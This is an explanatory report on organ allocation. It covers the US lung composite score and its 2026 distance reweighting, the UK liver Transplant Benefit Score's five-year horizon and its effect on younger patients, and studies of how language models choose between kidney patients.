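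The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start, holding the total number of transplants constant. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and had about 4.6 fewer deaths, while patients with types A and B would have had about 4.8 more deaths. By this estimate, the correction would have made access fairer but left total deaths roughly unchanged, at around 105. Lyden and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because it assumes nothing else relevant changed between the two periods.

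### Deaths, transplants and remaining gaps

The registry's figures since 2023 are encouraging but hard to attribute to the score. Valapour and colleagues count 3,375 adult lung transplants in 2024, a record. The transplant rate reached 352 per 100 patient-years, more than three times the rate in 2013. (One hundred patient-years could be 100 people each waiting a year or 200 each waiting six months.) Deaths on the waiting list fell from 18.2 per 100 patient-years in 2013 to 13.4 in 2023, then rose to 16.2 in 2024.

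Valapour and colleagues suggest that the new score at first moved the sickest patients off the list quickly and left a healthier group behind, so the low figure for 2023 may have been temporary. Rates per patient-year can also mislead when waiting times change. If 1,000 people wait six months on average and 80 die, the rate is 16 deaths per 100 patient-years. If the same number of people then wait half as long and 45 die, the rate rises to 18, even though fewer people died. Among the sickest quarter of candidates, the death rate was 37% lower in 2024 than in 2015, but most of those years came before the new score.

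Many other things changed at the same time. Hospitals recovered lungs from 421 more donors in 2024 than in 2023, and a growing share came from people who had died after their hearts stopped, a source hospitals once rarely used. New drugs have reduced the need for transplants among people with cystic fibrosis. HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes* (2025) describes a study that compared three periods and found substantially better results under the composite score. Because nobody ran the old rules alongside the new ones, the comparison cannot separate the score's effect from the effect of having more donors.

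Some gaps in access to transplants have narrowed. HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men* summarises a study of 6,878 candidates, in which women's adjusted transplant rate rose from 68% of men's in the year before the new score to 84% in the year after. Women tend to be shorter than men and so need smaller lungs, so the score's points for height may have helped. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review, also finds better access for women and short patients, but a continuing disadvantage for patients with type O blood or many antibodies.

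Transplant rates still differ considerably by height. In 2024, candidates of 180 cm or taller had the highest rate, and those between 150 and 160 cm the lowest. Candidates under 150 cm overtook the 150 to 160 cm group in 2023, probably because the scoring gives most of its height points to the very shortest. The 150 to 160 cm group also had the highest death rate of any height group, 19.1 per 100 patient-years, which Valapour and colleagues think may reflect a gap in the scoring. Type AB patients received transplants at more than three times the rate of type O patients. Black candidates received 250 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 366 for white candidates. Valapour and colleagues caution that differences by height or blood type are only unfair if equally sick patients have unequal access, which the raw figures cannot show.

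The composite score was not designed to equalise these rates. Blood type, antibodies and height together account for 15 points, and the participants in 2020 gave them 18% of the weight, so both the committee and the people it consulted wanted other attributes to outweigh these three in many cases.

### More weight on distance from 2026

The share of lung transplants using lungs from a hospital at least 500 miles away rose from 14% in 2019 to half in 2024. The top of a typical list now includes candidates from more hospitals, which makes offers slower and harder to arrange. The weights affect only offers that follow the ranking, and in October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that organ procurement organisations were increasingly offering lungs outside the order of the list. HRSA also reported that this rise had coincided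 with the composite score.

On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure and cut every other weight in proportion. The weights on urgency and survival fell from 25% each to 23.6%, and the weight on type O blood fell from 5% to 4.7%. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the measure, which took effect on 7 May 2026, will lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

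The board also replaced the curves for distance, which matters more than the increase in distance's weight from a tenth of the score to less than a sixth. Under the old curves, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points lower than one 400 nautical miles away. Under the new curve, the difference is nine points, or seven times as large. A patient with about 100 days to live now receives the same number of points for urgency.

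The lung committee opposed the new weights. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the committee voted unanimously "not to change the CAS [composite score] point allocation system". Public comments came only after the board's vote. In comments on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 17 patient organisations complained that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients. A laboratory director wrote that he could find no modelling for patients with many antibodies, and that offers outside the list had apparently declined before the change. LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organisation, accepted the board's authority but asked it to explain why it had overruled its own experts.

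The board had a serious reason to act, since a ranking is useful only if hospitals and procurement organisations can carry it out. But the participants in 2020 had given distance a weight of 10%, and nobody asked them or anyone like them whether they would accept more deaths on the waiting list in exchange for simpler logistics. The original weights had a reasonable claim to pass the legitimacy test because patients and professionals had helped to choose them over two years of consultation, and the 2026 weights have a weaker claim.

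OPTN intends to use composite scores for other organs too. Its board adopted the approach for future allocation policies in December 2018, and lungs went first because their rules already included formulas for urgency and survival. Each organ's committee has to choose its own attributes, weights and curves rather than reuse those for lungs, because an attribute can matter more for one organ than another. For example, a person who donated a kidney may later need one partly because of the donation, which is a much stronger reason to give past donors priority than the lung committee could find.

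## Liver transplants in the United Kingdom: maximising predicted benefit

The American lung score combines several goals, such as saving the sickest patients and giving priority to children. The United Kingdom's liver scheme, which began on 20 March 2018, ranks most adults only by how much longer they would probably live with the available liver than without a transplant. Its designers could estimate each attribute's effect on survival from past patients' records, so they did not ask people how many points each attribute deserved. But they still had to decide how many years of survival to count. They chose five, which patient groups say underestimates what younger people would gain.

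### How the scheme offers a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, used to offer each liver to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor had died. The centre chose one of its own patients, mainly by need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced these zones with a national list for livers from donors who have died of a brain injury. A few groups come first, such as patients whose livers have suddenly failed. A computer then calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each adult with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer. The liver is offered to the patient with the highest score, whose doctors can decline it.

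About half of donated livers come from people who died after their hearts stopped, according to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity. The nearest transplant centre still decides who gets these. The computer sets aside about 10% of the livers on the national list, chosen at random, for patients with "variant syndromes", which are conditions, such as unbearable itching, that justify a transplant but have lower priority. Within this group, the scheme considers how long people have waited rather than how much longer they would live.

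NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors over seven and a half years. The score directly determined the recipient in 2,389 of them, a little over a third, because the scheme had offered those livers to named patients with chronic disease or cancer. The smaller figure excludes a few months in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted named offers.

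### Two forecasts and one score

The score comes from two statistical models. One predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and the other how long the same patient would live with this particular liver. Both stop counting after five years, or 1,826 days:

The Transplant Benefit Score is the number of days a patient is expected to be alive over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus the number expected over the same period without a transplant.

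The expected number of days is the sum of the patient's chances of being alive on each day. In this invented example, the table gives the average chance for each year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With this liver | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 4.43 |
| Without a transplant | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The gain is 3.13 years, which gives a score of about 1,140. Nobody can score more than 1,826, however long they would live after the fifth year.

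The models use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The patient facts include age and recent blood tests, and the donor facts include age, blood group and medical conditions. Because the models use facts about the donor, a patient's score is different for each liver.

On 4 October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the numbers that the models use to turn these facts into forecasts, but kept the five-year horizon. In May 2023, after discussions with the doctors who monitor the scheme, the organisation removed the effect of whether the patient was in hospital, although this factor had been statistically significant. People therefore still decide which predictors count. They can also make technical mistakes. In September 2019, an untested change introduced with new kidney and pancreas schemes affected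 which patients appeared on the list of named offers, and it stayed in place for eight days.

### Why the designers chose benefit

Two hypothetical patients illustrate the designers' options. Patient A is 30 and would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one. Patient B is 65 and would live one year without a transplant and ten with one. A scheme based on need would give the liver to B, who will die sooner without it. A scheme based on utility, meaning survival after the transplant, would give it to A. A scheme based on benefit, meaning the years a transplant adds, would also give it to A, who would gain 37 years compared with B's nine.

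A working group began to compare these approaches in November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was instructed to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* also uses that day as the starting point for judging any national scheme in the UK. The starting point matters because a hospital that measured survival only from the day of the operation could improve its results by choosing healthier patients, and the deaths of those it passed over would not appear in the figures.

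In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues described how they tested the options. They built the two survival models from registry data, then simulated which patients in a separate group would have received each liver if livers were allocated by need, utility or benefit. Benefit did best overall when they compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life. The simulation could show which rule best served those two aims, but the working group's instructions had already set the aims.

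### How the horizon changes the ranking

Benefit does not yet settle the choice between A and B, because the answer depends on how many years the scheme counts.

| Years counted | A's gain | B's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | B |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | B |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| 20 | 17 | 9 | A |
| Whole lifetime | 37 | 9 | A |

Over five years, both patients would survive the whole period with a transplant, so the only difference is that A would live two years longer without one. A's other 35 years after the transplant are not counted. Over a lifetime, A gains four times as much as B. Every row is based on the same forecasts, and no medical fact determines which to use.

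The designers chose the short horizon because they lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient groups. A 30-year forecast would have relied on patients who had their transplants decades ago, when treatment was different. However, leaving out the later years is still a judgement about them, since it gives them a value of zero.

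A defender of the five-year horizon could also argue that the lifetime figures exaggerate what A would lose, because they compare a transplant now with no transplant at all, and A can probably wait. If B gets this liver and A gets another within three years, both live, whereas B will probably die if A gets this one. This argument works only if A gets a later liver. If older and sicker patients keep joining the list, A may have to become much sicker before reaching the top, and could become too ill for surgery.

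Real patients also differ less than A and B. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who received a liver with people who did not, over a period longer than five years. The average gain was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 years for older patients. These averages also include survival only up to a limit, and the people who received livers may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. Still, they suggest that a moderately longer horizon would mainly remove the advantage of patients in their seventies, and perhaps some of the advantage of those in their sixties, rather than simply put the youngest first.

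### What happened to younger patients

After 2018, older patients received a larger share of livers and younger patients a smaller one. NHS Blood and Transplant reported a statistically significant change in the ages of people who received livers from brain-dead donors (p = 0.00066), while the median age of adults joining the waiting list stayed between 54 and 56.

To find out why, researchers applied the score to people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed over two decades, filling gaps with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The researchers measured severity with UKELD, a British liver disease score. Patients normally need a UKELD score of at least 49 to join the list, and a score above 60 means highly urgent disease.

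| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored almost twice as high as the younger ones, although their liver disease was no more severe. The age groups also did not differ on two American and European severity scores. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely while their UKELD was still below 49, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The allocation systems in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries did not prioritise patients by age in this way.

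Nearly all of the gap comes from the forecast of survival without a transplant, which differs by about 600 days between the two age groups. The forecast with a transplant differs by only 26 days. Most patients in both groups would survive most of the five years after a transplant, so this forecast hardly distinguishes between them, just as one-year survival hardly distinguished between lung patients. The score is meant to balance need and utility, but it depends mostly on the first model's estimate of need.

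The age dispute therefore has a factual part and a moral part. The factual part is whether a 65-year-old would die so much sooner than a 35-year-old with similar blood tests. Older people tend to be less able to survive a serious illness, so some difference is plausible. But the researchers warn that limited follow-up and biases in waiting-list data may have reduced the forecasts' accuracy. For example, if doctors used to find livers quickly for young patients who were getting worse, the records would contain few young people who deteriorated and died waiting. A model that failed to correct for this would predict that young patients can safely wait.

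Better data could settle that part, but not whether to count the years after the fifth. Even with accurate forecasts, the scheme would leave out most of A's later life. Counting A's whole lifetime would fix that, but the estimate of how long A can wait could still be wrong.

### The case for the scheme

The strongest evidence for the scheme is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, according to Allen and colleagues. They also report that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplants did not get worse, even though the scheme gave more livers to patients in immediate danger. The working group had asked for these results.

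Death rates on the list also became more equal across ages, partly because livers shifted towards older patients, who had been more likely to die waiting. Someone who thinks that every patient on the list has the same claim to survive the wait should conclude that the new scheme corrected a disadvantage to older people, and that returning to the previous age mix would be a step backwards. The counts cannot settle whether a death at 30 is a greater loss than a death at 68, as a critic might think. But that critic is asking for priority for the young, which is a different demand from equal treatment.

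Later figures are less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so in at least one year it was no better than before. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after it. NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant change in survival 90 days or one year after a transplant.

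These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the score. The scheme also replaced regional offers with national ones, which might have saved lives under any sensible ranking. Several centres then stopped adult transplants temporarily during the pandemic, and the number of available livers varied from year to year. The simulation avoids some of these problems because it applied different rules to the same patients, but its results depend on the survival models that critics question.

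### Patients with liver cancer

Cancer makes the benefit of a transplant especially hard to predict. Blood tests measure how badly a liver is failing, but a patient with a growing tumour may have a liver that still works fairly well. If the tumour becomes too advanced, a transplant may no longer help, and the hospital will take the patient off the list. A model trained only on deaths on the list could then miss the deaths of people who had left it, and so underestimate the risk of waiting. The scheme uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, but this doesn't remove the problem if the records are incomplete.

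PSC Support says that monitoring led to a change in the algorithm to address an "unintended consequence" for people with hepatocellular carcinoma. The patient groups cite a 2023 letter in *The Lancet* whose title describes the algorithm's output as "implausible". In April 2025, they were still asking whether the change had worked. They had reason to ask, because total deaths on the waiting list can fall while one group of patients does worse.

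### What patients asked for

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2024 and 2025. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited transplant recipients, people on the list and their families to complete a survey about the scheme's goals. Seven patient organisations sent the reviewers a joint statement, which 103 people signed within a week. The organisations welcomed the fall in deaths but wanted the calculation checked by independent experts and clearly explained to the public. They also asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight on age and to count more of the years of survival after the fifth.

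They also wanted the scheme to take account of patients' quality of life while they wait. The Transplant Benefit Score counts every day of survival equally, without the quality weights that Oregon used. One recipient, who was 39 at the time of the transplant, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on a sofa. Others reported thoughts of suicide. Many of the people affected have primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that doctors usually diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. People with PSC can be desperately unwell for years without being close to death, and the score gives them lower priority because they can survive those years.

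A needs-based score that includes suffering would help these patients, but patients, the public or a committee would have to decide how to weigh a year of constant itching against a 10% risk of death. The current scheme avoids that question, and eliciting an answer would raise the same problems that appeared in the kidney surveys and in Oregon.

### The review's recommendations

The draft recommendations accepted much of the criticism. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from 29 September 2025, describes a simpler, needs-based score that would add quality of life and other clinical factors to UKELD. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal against their priority, and people could work out their scores with a calculator. Patients with cancer and variant syndromes would join the other patients in a single system, and patients with some diagnoses would get standard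 extra points.

Besides repairing the forecasts, these changes would replace the objective that the working group had recommended in 2014 with a needs-based score, making it less important to predict survival after a transplant. The appeals process would bring back some human judgement about individual patients, as the lung system's review board does. PSC Support backed the draft but pointed out that the draft itself identified no reliable tool for measuring quality of life in this setting. PSC Support also wanted local centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors had been using these livers to help PSC patients who did badly under the national score.

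In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the Edinburgh study of the score's effect on younger patients. Completing the review did not itself change anyone's score, and patient groups had reason to be impatient. According to PSC Support, some changes that the scheme's advisers had already agreed had still not been made after more than five years.

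### Public attitudes to AI in liver allocation

The Transplant Benefit Score is a statistical formula, not an AI system that chooses its own goals, but people's attitudes to AI help to show what they want from an automated ranking. In Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues' survey of 172 people in the UK, 69.2% found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable, and 72.7% said it would not make them less likely to donate their organs. However, if even a small part of the remaining quarter stopped donating, the loss of livers could outweigh the benefit of a better ranking.

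Participants thought AI would be more consistent and less biased than people, but they worried that it would dehumanise health care and miss important details. They considered accuracy, impartiality and consistency more important in a decision-maker than empathy or a process they could understand. The patient groups cared much more about understanding the score. The ranking directly affects people waiting for a liver but not most of the survey's participants, so the legitimacy test could give different results for the two groups.

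The participants also approved of considering urgency, chances of survival, life-years gained, age, quality of life, past and future drinking, and whether a patient would take medication as instructed. Most opposed considering crime, gender, social disadvantage or future contributions to society. The scheme matches these views by basing priority on survival, but departs from them by leaving out quality of life. The participants approved of considering age, but not necessarily of the way the score uses it. Respondents to Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey generally favoured younger patients, whereas the liver score tends to favour older ones.

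This pilot survey had a small online sample and asked about AI in general, so it is weak evidence that the public would accept the Transplant Benefit Score. It is even weaker evidence that people would accept the score after learning about the five-year horizon and its effect on A and B.

### A wrong proxy and a disputed objective

An American algorithm's failure was more clearly a mistake. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that selected patients for programmes offering extra care for complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for need. Its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less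 access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024, the US government issued a rule barring health-care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools. The rule also requires providers to search for risky tools, but only among those that use traits such as race as an input, which this software did not.

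Cost was the wrong proxy because the programmes were meant to help people with the greatest health needs. Anyone who shared that aim could compare patients' illnesses with their scores and see the error. Correcting it required measuring something different, but did not require anyone to give up a moral view.

The choice between A and B, by contrast, depends on what the objective should be, which more accurate measurement will not settle. Two doctors could agree on every forecast and still disagree about who should get the liver, because one wants to prevent the most imminent death and the other wants to save the most years of life.

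The five-year horizon can be either kind of problem, depending on the scheme's purpose. If the purpose is to save as many years of life as possible, and the designers stopped at five only because they lacked data, the five-year gain is a proxy that fails for patients like A. If the purpose is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, the short horizon does little harm. The working group's instructions included both aims but no ranking of them. The aims conflict for A and B, because B would probably die within a year if A received the liver, and A could lose 37 years of life if B received it.

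## Language models asked to choose between patients

In the systems described so far, committees, researchers or statisticians produced the weights, which could be written down and checked. Nobody sets weights for allocation in a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of writing. Its makers then train it further to give answers people approve of. If someone describes two patients and asks which should get a kidney, the model will usually name one. Any values in that answer come from its general training and the wording of the question, called the prompt. Researchers can only infer the model's priorities by asking it to choose between many pairs of patients, as they do with people.

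None of the studies below tested a system that allocates real organs. They matter in practice because doctors and patients already consult language models, so a model's priorities could influence a decision that a person formally makes.

### Clear cases and contested ones

John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce released *Who Gets the Kidney?* in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They gave questions from three of the earlier kidney surveys to nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer models.

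The first questions used 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues. The patients differed in age, daily alcoholic drinks and number of dependants, and each model answered all 14 questions 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people had. The models matched people's choices less well when the number of dependants differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants if nothing else differed, but chose differently from people when age or drinking differed too.

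The models also gave conflicting answers. One choice was between a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drank. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never did. A hospital that relied on such advice could reverse how it prioritises patients with dependants by switching to another company's model, even if nobody there had discussed the change.

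The second set was Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles. Each model compared each of the 28 possible pairs 30 times. Every model had the same top two and bottom two profiles as people did, but they differed on the four in between. The table shows the share of its comparisons that each profile won.

| Profile | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
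| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | 63% | 60% | 57% | 72% | 43% |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 56% | 58% | 72% | 47% | 68% |
| 30, frequent drinking, cancer | 44% | 42% | 29% | 53% | 34% |
| 70, rare drinking, cancer | 36% | 41% | 43% | 31% | 51% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the profiles in the same order as people. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave light drinking priority over youth. Several models decided almost entirely on one attribute. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the lighter drinker regardless of the patients' age and health, and both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other attributes. This is a lexicographic rule, in which other attributes matter only when patients tie on the most important one. Dickerson and his colleagues contrast this with people, who are more willing to trade one attribute against another.

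Despite the contrast in win rates, DeepSeek-R1's priorities would match the majority's choice in all 28 pairs in Freedman and colleagues' survey, because both put age first, then drinking, then health. But the model picks the same patient nearly every time, even when the survey vote was close, so its choices don't reflect the size of the majority. Such a model could pass the agreement test while giving its users no sign that, in such a case, almost half of the public would choose differently.

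The third set came from Boerstler and colleagues. The models matched people on the easy pairs, where more than 90% of people agreed. On the contested pairs, most models often chose the patient that most people had not chosen. They gave more weight to life-years gained and to working hours after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Models also did not let a patient's children or light drinking make up for serious past crimes, although people sometimes did. The majority in some of these pairs was small and changeable, so disagreeing with it is a minor fault. The consistent difference in priorities is better evidence that the models were applying other values.

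### One model and many people

In each of the 14 pairs, the less popular patient is the one that people, or a given model, chose less often. Across all the pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went to their less popular patient. For the models, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A low share means that the answers were uniform, but they could still differ from people's.

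A critic can object to this comparison because the human answers came from many people with different values, while each model's answers came from a single system questioned repeatedly. One person questioned that way would also look uniform. Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost never changed their answers on easy pairs and did so only occasionally on hard ones, so the models were about as consistent as a person who has made up their mind.

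Dickerson and his colleagues reply that they are asking what happens when one system answers everybody's questions, not treating a model as a population. Suppose 100 hospitals face the same choice between two kinds of patient, and 55 of their committees would favour the first kind and 45 the second. Both kinds get some kidneys when the committees decide, but the second kind may get none if all 100 hospitals follow the same model.

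The reply is convincing about that use of a model, but it doesn't show that a model's answers should vary. A national scheme also applies one policy to everyone, and varying the answers at random would treat identical patients differently. Showing users how divided people are would be better, and the researchers recommend presenting several defensible choices with realistic frequencies. The objection also doesn't affect their other findings, because whether a model puts drinking before age, or counts dependants against a patient, doesn't depend on how much its answers vary.

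### Small changes to the prompt

The researchers repeated the 14 pairs, either asking each question in a fresh conversation, shuffling the order of the questions, or describing Patient B before Patient A. None of these changes gives a moral reason to choose differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all its preferences, but Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed five of the 14 when each question was in a fresh conversation, and five when Patient B was described first. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed six when the questions were shuffled. Nearly all the reversals were in the seven pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants, which suggests that the models had no firm priority regarding dependants.

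Memory of earlier questions also affected how the models chose among the eight patient profiles. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku normally prioritized drinking over age, but they prioritized age when asked each question without the earlier ones. Without that memory, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whichever patient the prompt called "Patient A" when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health.

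A further test varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's output. At the default setting of 1, GPT-4o always chose a patient with two dependants over an otherwise identical patient with one. At both 0 and 2, it always chose the other patient. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern, and all four models also switched from the lighter to the heavier drinker in one other pair. A difference in how the researchers presented those two pairs seems a more likely explanation than randomness, because the reversal was complete and appeared whether the temperature went up or down. These results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of temperature. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's match with people's ranking did depend on the setting. At a temperature of 2, it put the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above the healthy 30-year-old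 who drank heavily.

People's answers are unstable too, but asking a person several times helps to reveal a settled view. Averaging a model's repeated answers to one prompt would hide the instability, because those answers may agree with each other but all change when the prompt changes.

### Declining to choose

People flipped a coin in about 30% of their answers when McElfresh and colleagues gave them that option. Language models given the same option almost always picked a patient. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin most often, but still much less than people. Dickerson and his colleagues then reworded the option to say that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The models still picked a patient in the overwhelming majority of answers, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini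 2.0 Flash.

An unsure doctor who asks such a model for advice will therefore tend to get a firm answer in the cases where many people would hesitate. The researchers worry that this could push users into decisions they would otherwise have discussed or put off.

### Training a model on people's answers

Dickerson and his colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller models, which means they followed the models' general training with more training on examples of the task. The examples came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The first 30 answers from each person made up a training set of 3,960 examples, and the last ten made up a test set of 1,320. For comparison, they trained a small neural network and a decision tree (a simple chart of yes-or-no questions) on the same training set.

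| Share of people's answers predicted | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | | 76.6% | | 66.6% |
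| Decision tree | | 77.6% | | 64.4% |

Before the extra training, none of the language models predicted people's choices between two patients much better than a coin toss. The training raised Qwen3's accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, but it still scored slightly below the decision tree. The gap is about 12 answers out of 1,320, so the two are best regarded as equal. The tree uses at most four questions to make a prediction. A committee could print it on one page, argue about each branch and change the ones it disliked, which nobody can do with Qwen3's 14 billion parameters. For this task, the large model was more expensive and harder to understand than the tree, and no better at predicting people's choices.

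The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because every patient was a list of three numbers, and simple methods handle such data well. A language model might be more useful for reading a doctor's letter or noticing a circumstance that nobody had thought to make an attribute, but this experiment didn't test either. Even in those cases, a hospital could use the language model to extract the facts and a formula that people can read to weigh them.

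Fine-tuning also made the models choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their flips fell on questions where the person had chosen a patient. When the person had flipped, the models picked a patient more than 75% of the time. If people flip a coin 30% of the time, a model that flipped at random would misplace 70% of its flips, so the fine-tuned models did only modestly better than chance. Some of the error was unavoidable, because different people hesitate over different pairs of patients and the models were not told who was answering.

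To test whether a model could learn one person's values, the researchers put 20 of that person's answers in the prompt and asked the model to predict the other 20. With two options, the examples made four of the eight models more accurate and the other four less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 58% to 64%, while GPT-4o fell from 61% to 57%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers was 77% accurate, and a small neural network was 82% accurate. The 20 answers were therefore enough to predict a person's choices fairly well, but the language models made poor use of them in the prompt.

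### Blame without consequences

Two studies from August 2026 examine more specific values. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested whether models that hold a patient responsible for an illness also give that patient lower priority. They used 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all released in 2026. Newer models have appeared since. They ran seven of the 12 both with and without "reasoning", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations. The human answers used for comparison came from a 2024 survey by Chan and colleagues.

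In the first part, two patients needed the same kidney, and the only difference between them was that Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. In the scenario, Patient A received the kidney for that reason. People and models then rated Patient B's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
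|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

These ratings were close, and both people and models were more lenient if Patient B had given up the habit after the diagnosis. In every case in the second part, Patient B had given it up, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as Patient A. The question was who should get the kidney, with "decide randomly" as a third option. People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time, Patient B 3.2% of the time and a random decision the rest of the time. The models chose a random decision in 82.6% of their answers. They also rated deciding by the habit as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with people's 3.9.

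Not every model followed the pattern. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people overall, but gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of its answers.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models hardly ever flip a coin. To test whether the wording explained the difference, Hosseini and colleagues offered five of the models a coin flip instead of a random decision, but the share that took the third option only fell from 79% to 74%. They suggest, more plausibly, that the results differ because the patients in the earlier study differed in age, dependants or health, which many people accept as reasons for choosing one patient over another, whereas here they differed only in blame.

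The same design helps answer a question the kidney exchange survey left open, whether people passed over heavy drinkers out of blame or because they expected worse results. Here the patients' prospects were equal and most people still preferred Patient A, so blame must account for at least part of their choices. Models may instead count drinking mainly as a sign of a worse outcome, which would explain why several put it first in *Who Gets the Kidney?* and most ignored it here. This is a guess, since only Llama 3.3 was in both studies.

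The models' ratings depended far more than people's on what the patient could have known. When Patient B had no easy way to learn that the habit was dangerous, the models' rating of responsibility for the kidney failure dropped from 5.07 to 2.08 out of 7. People's average ratings on the study's four questions varied by at most 0.61. The models' ratings were about as lenient when a person or an AI had wrongly told Patient B that the habit was safe.

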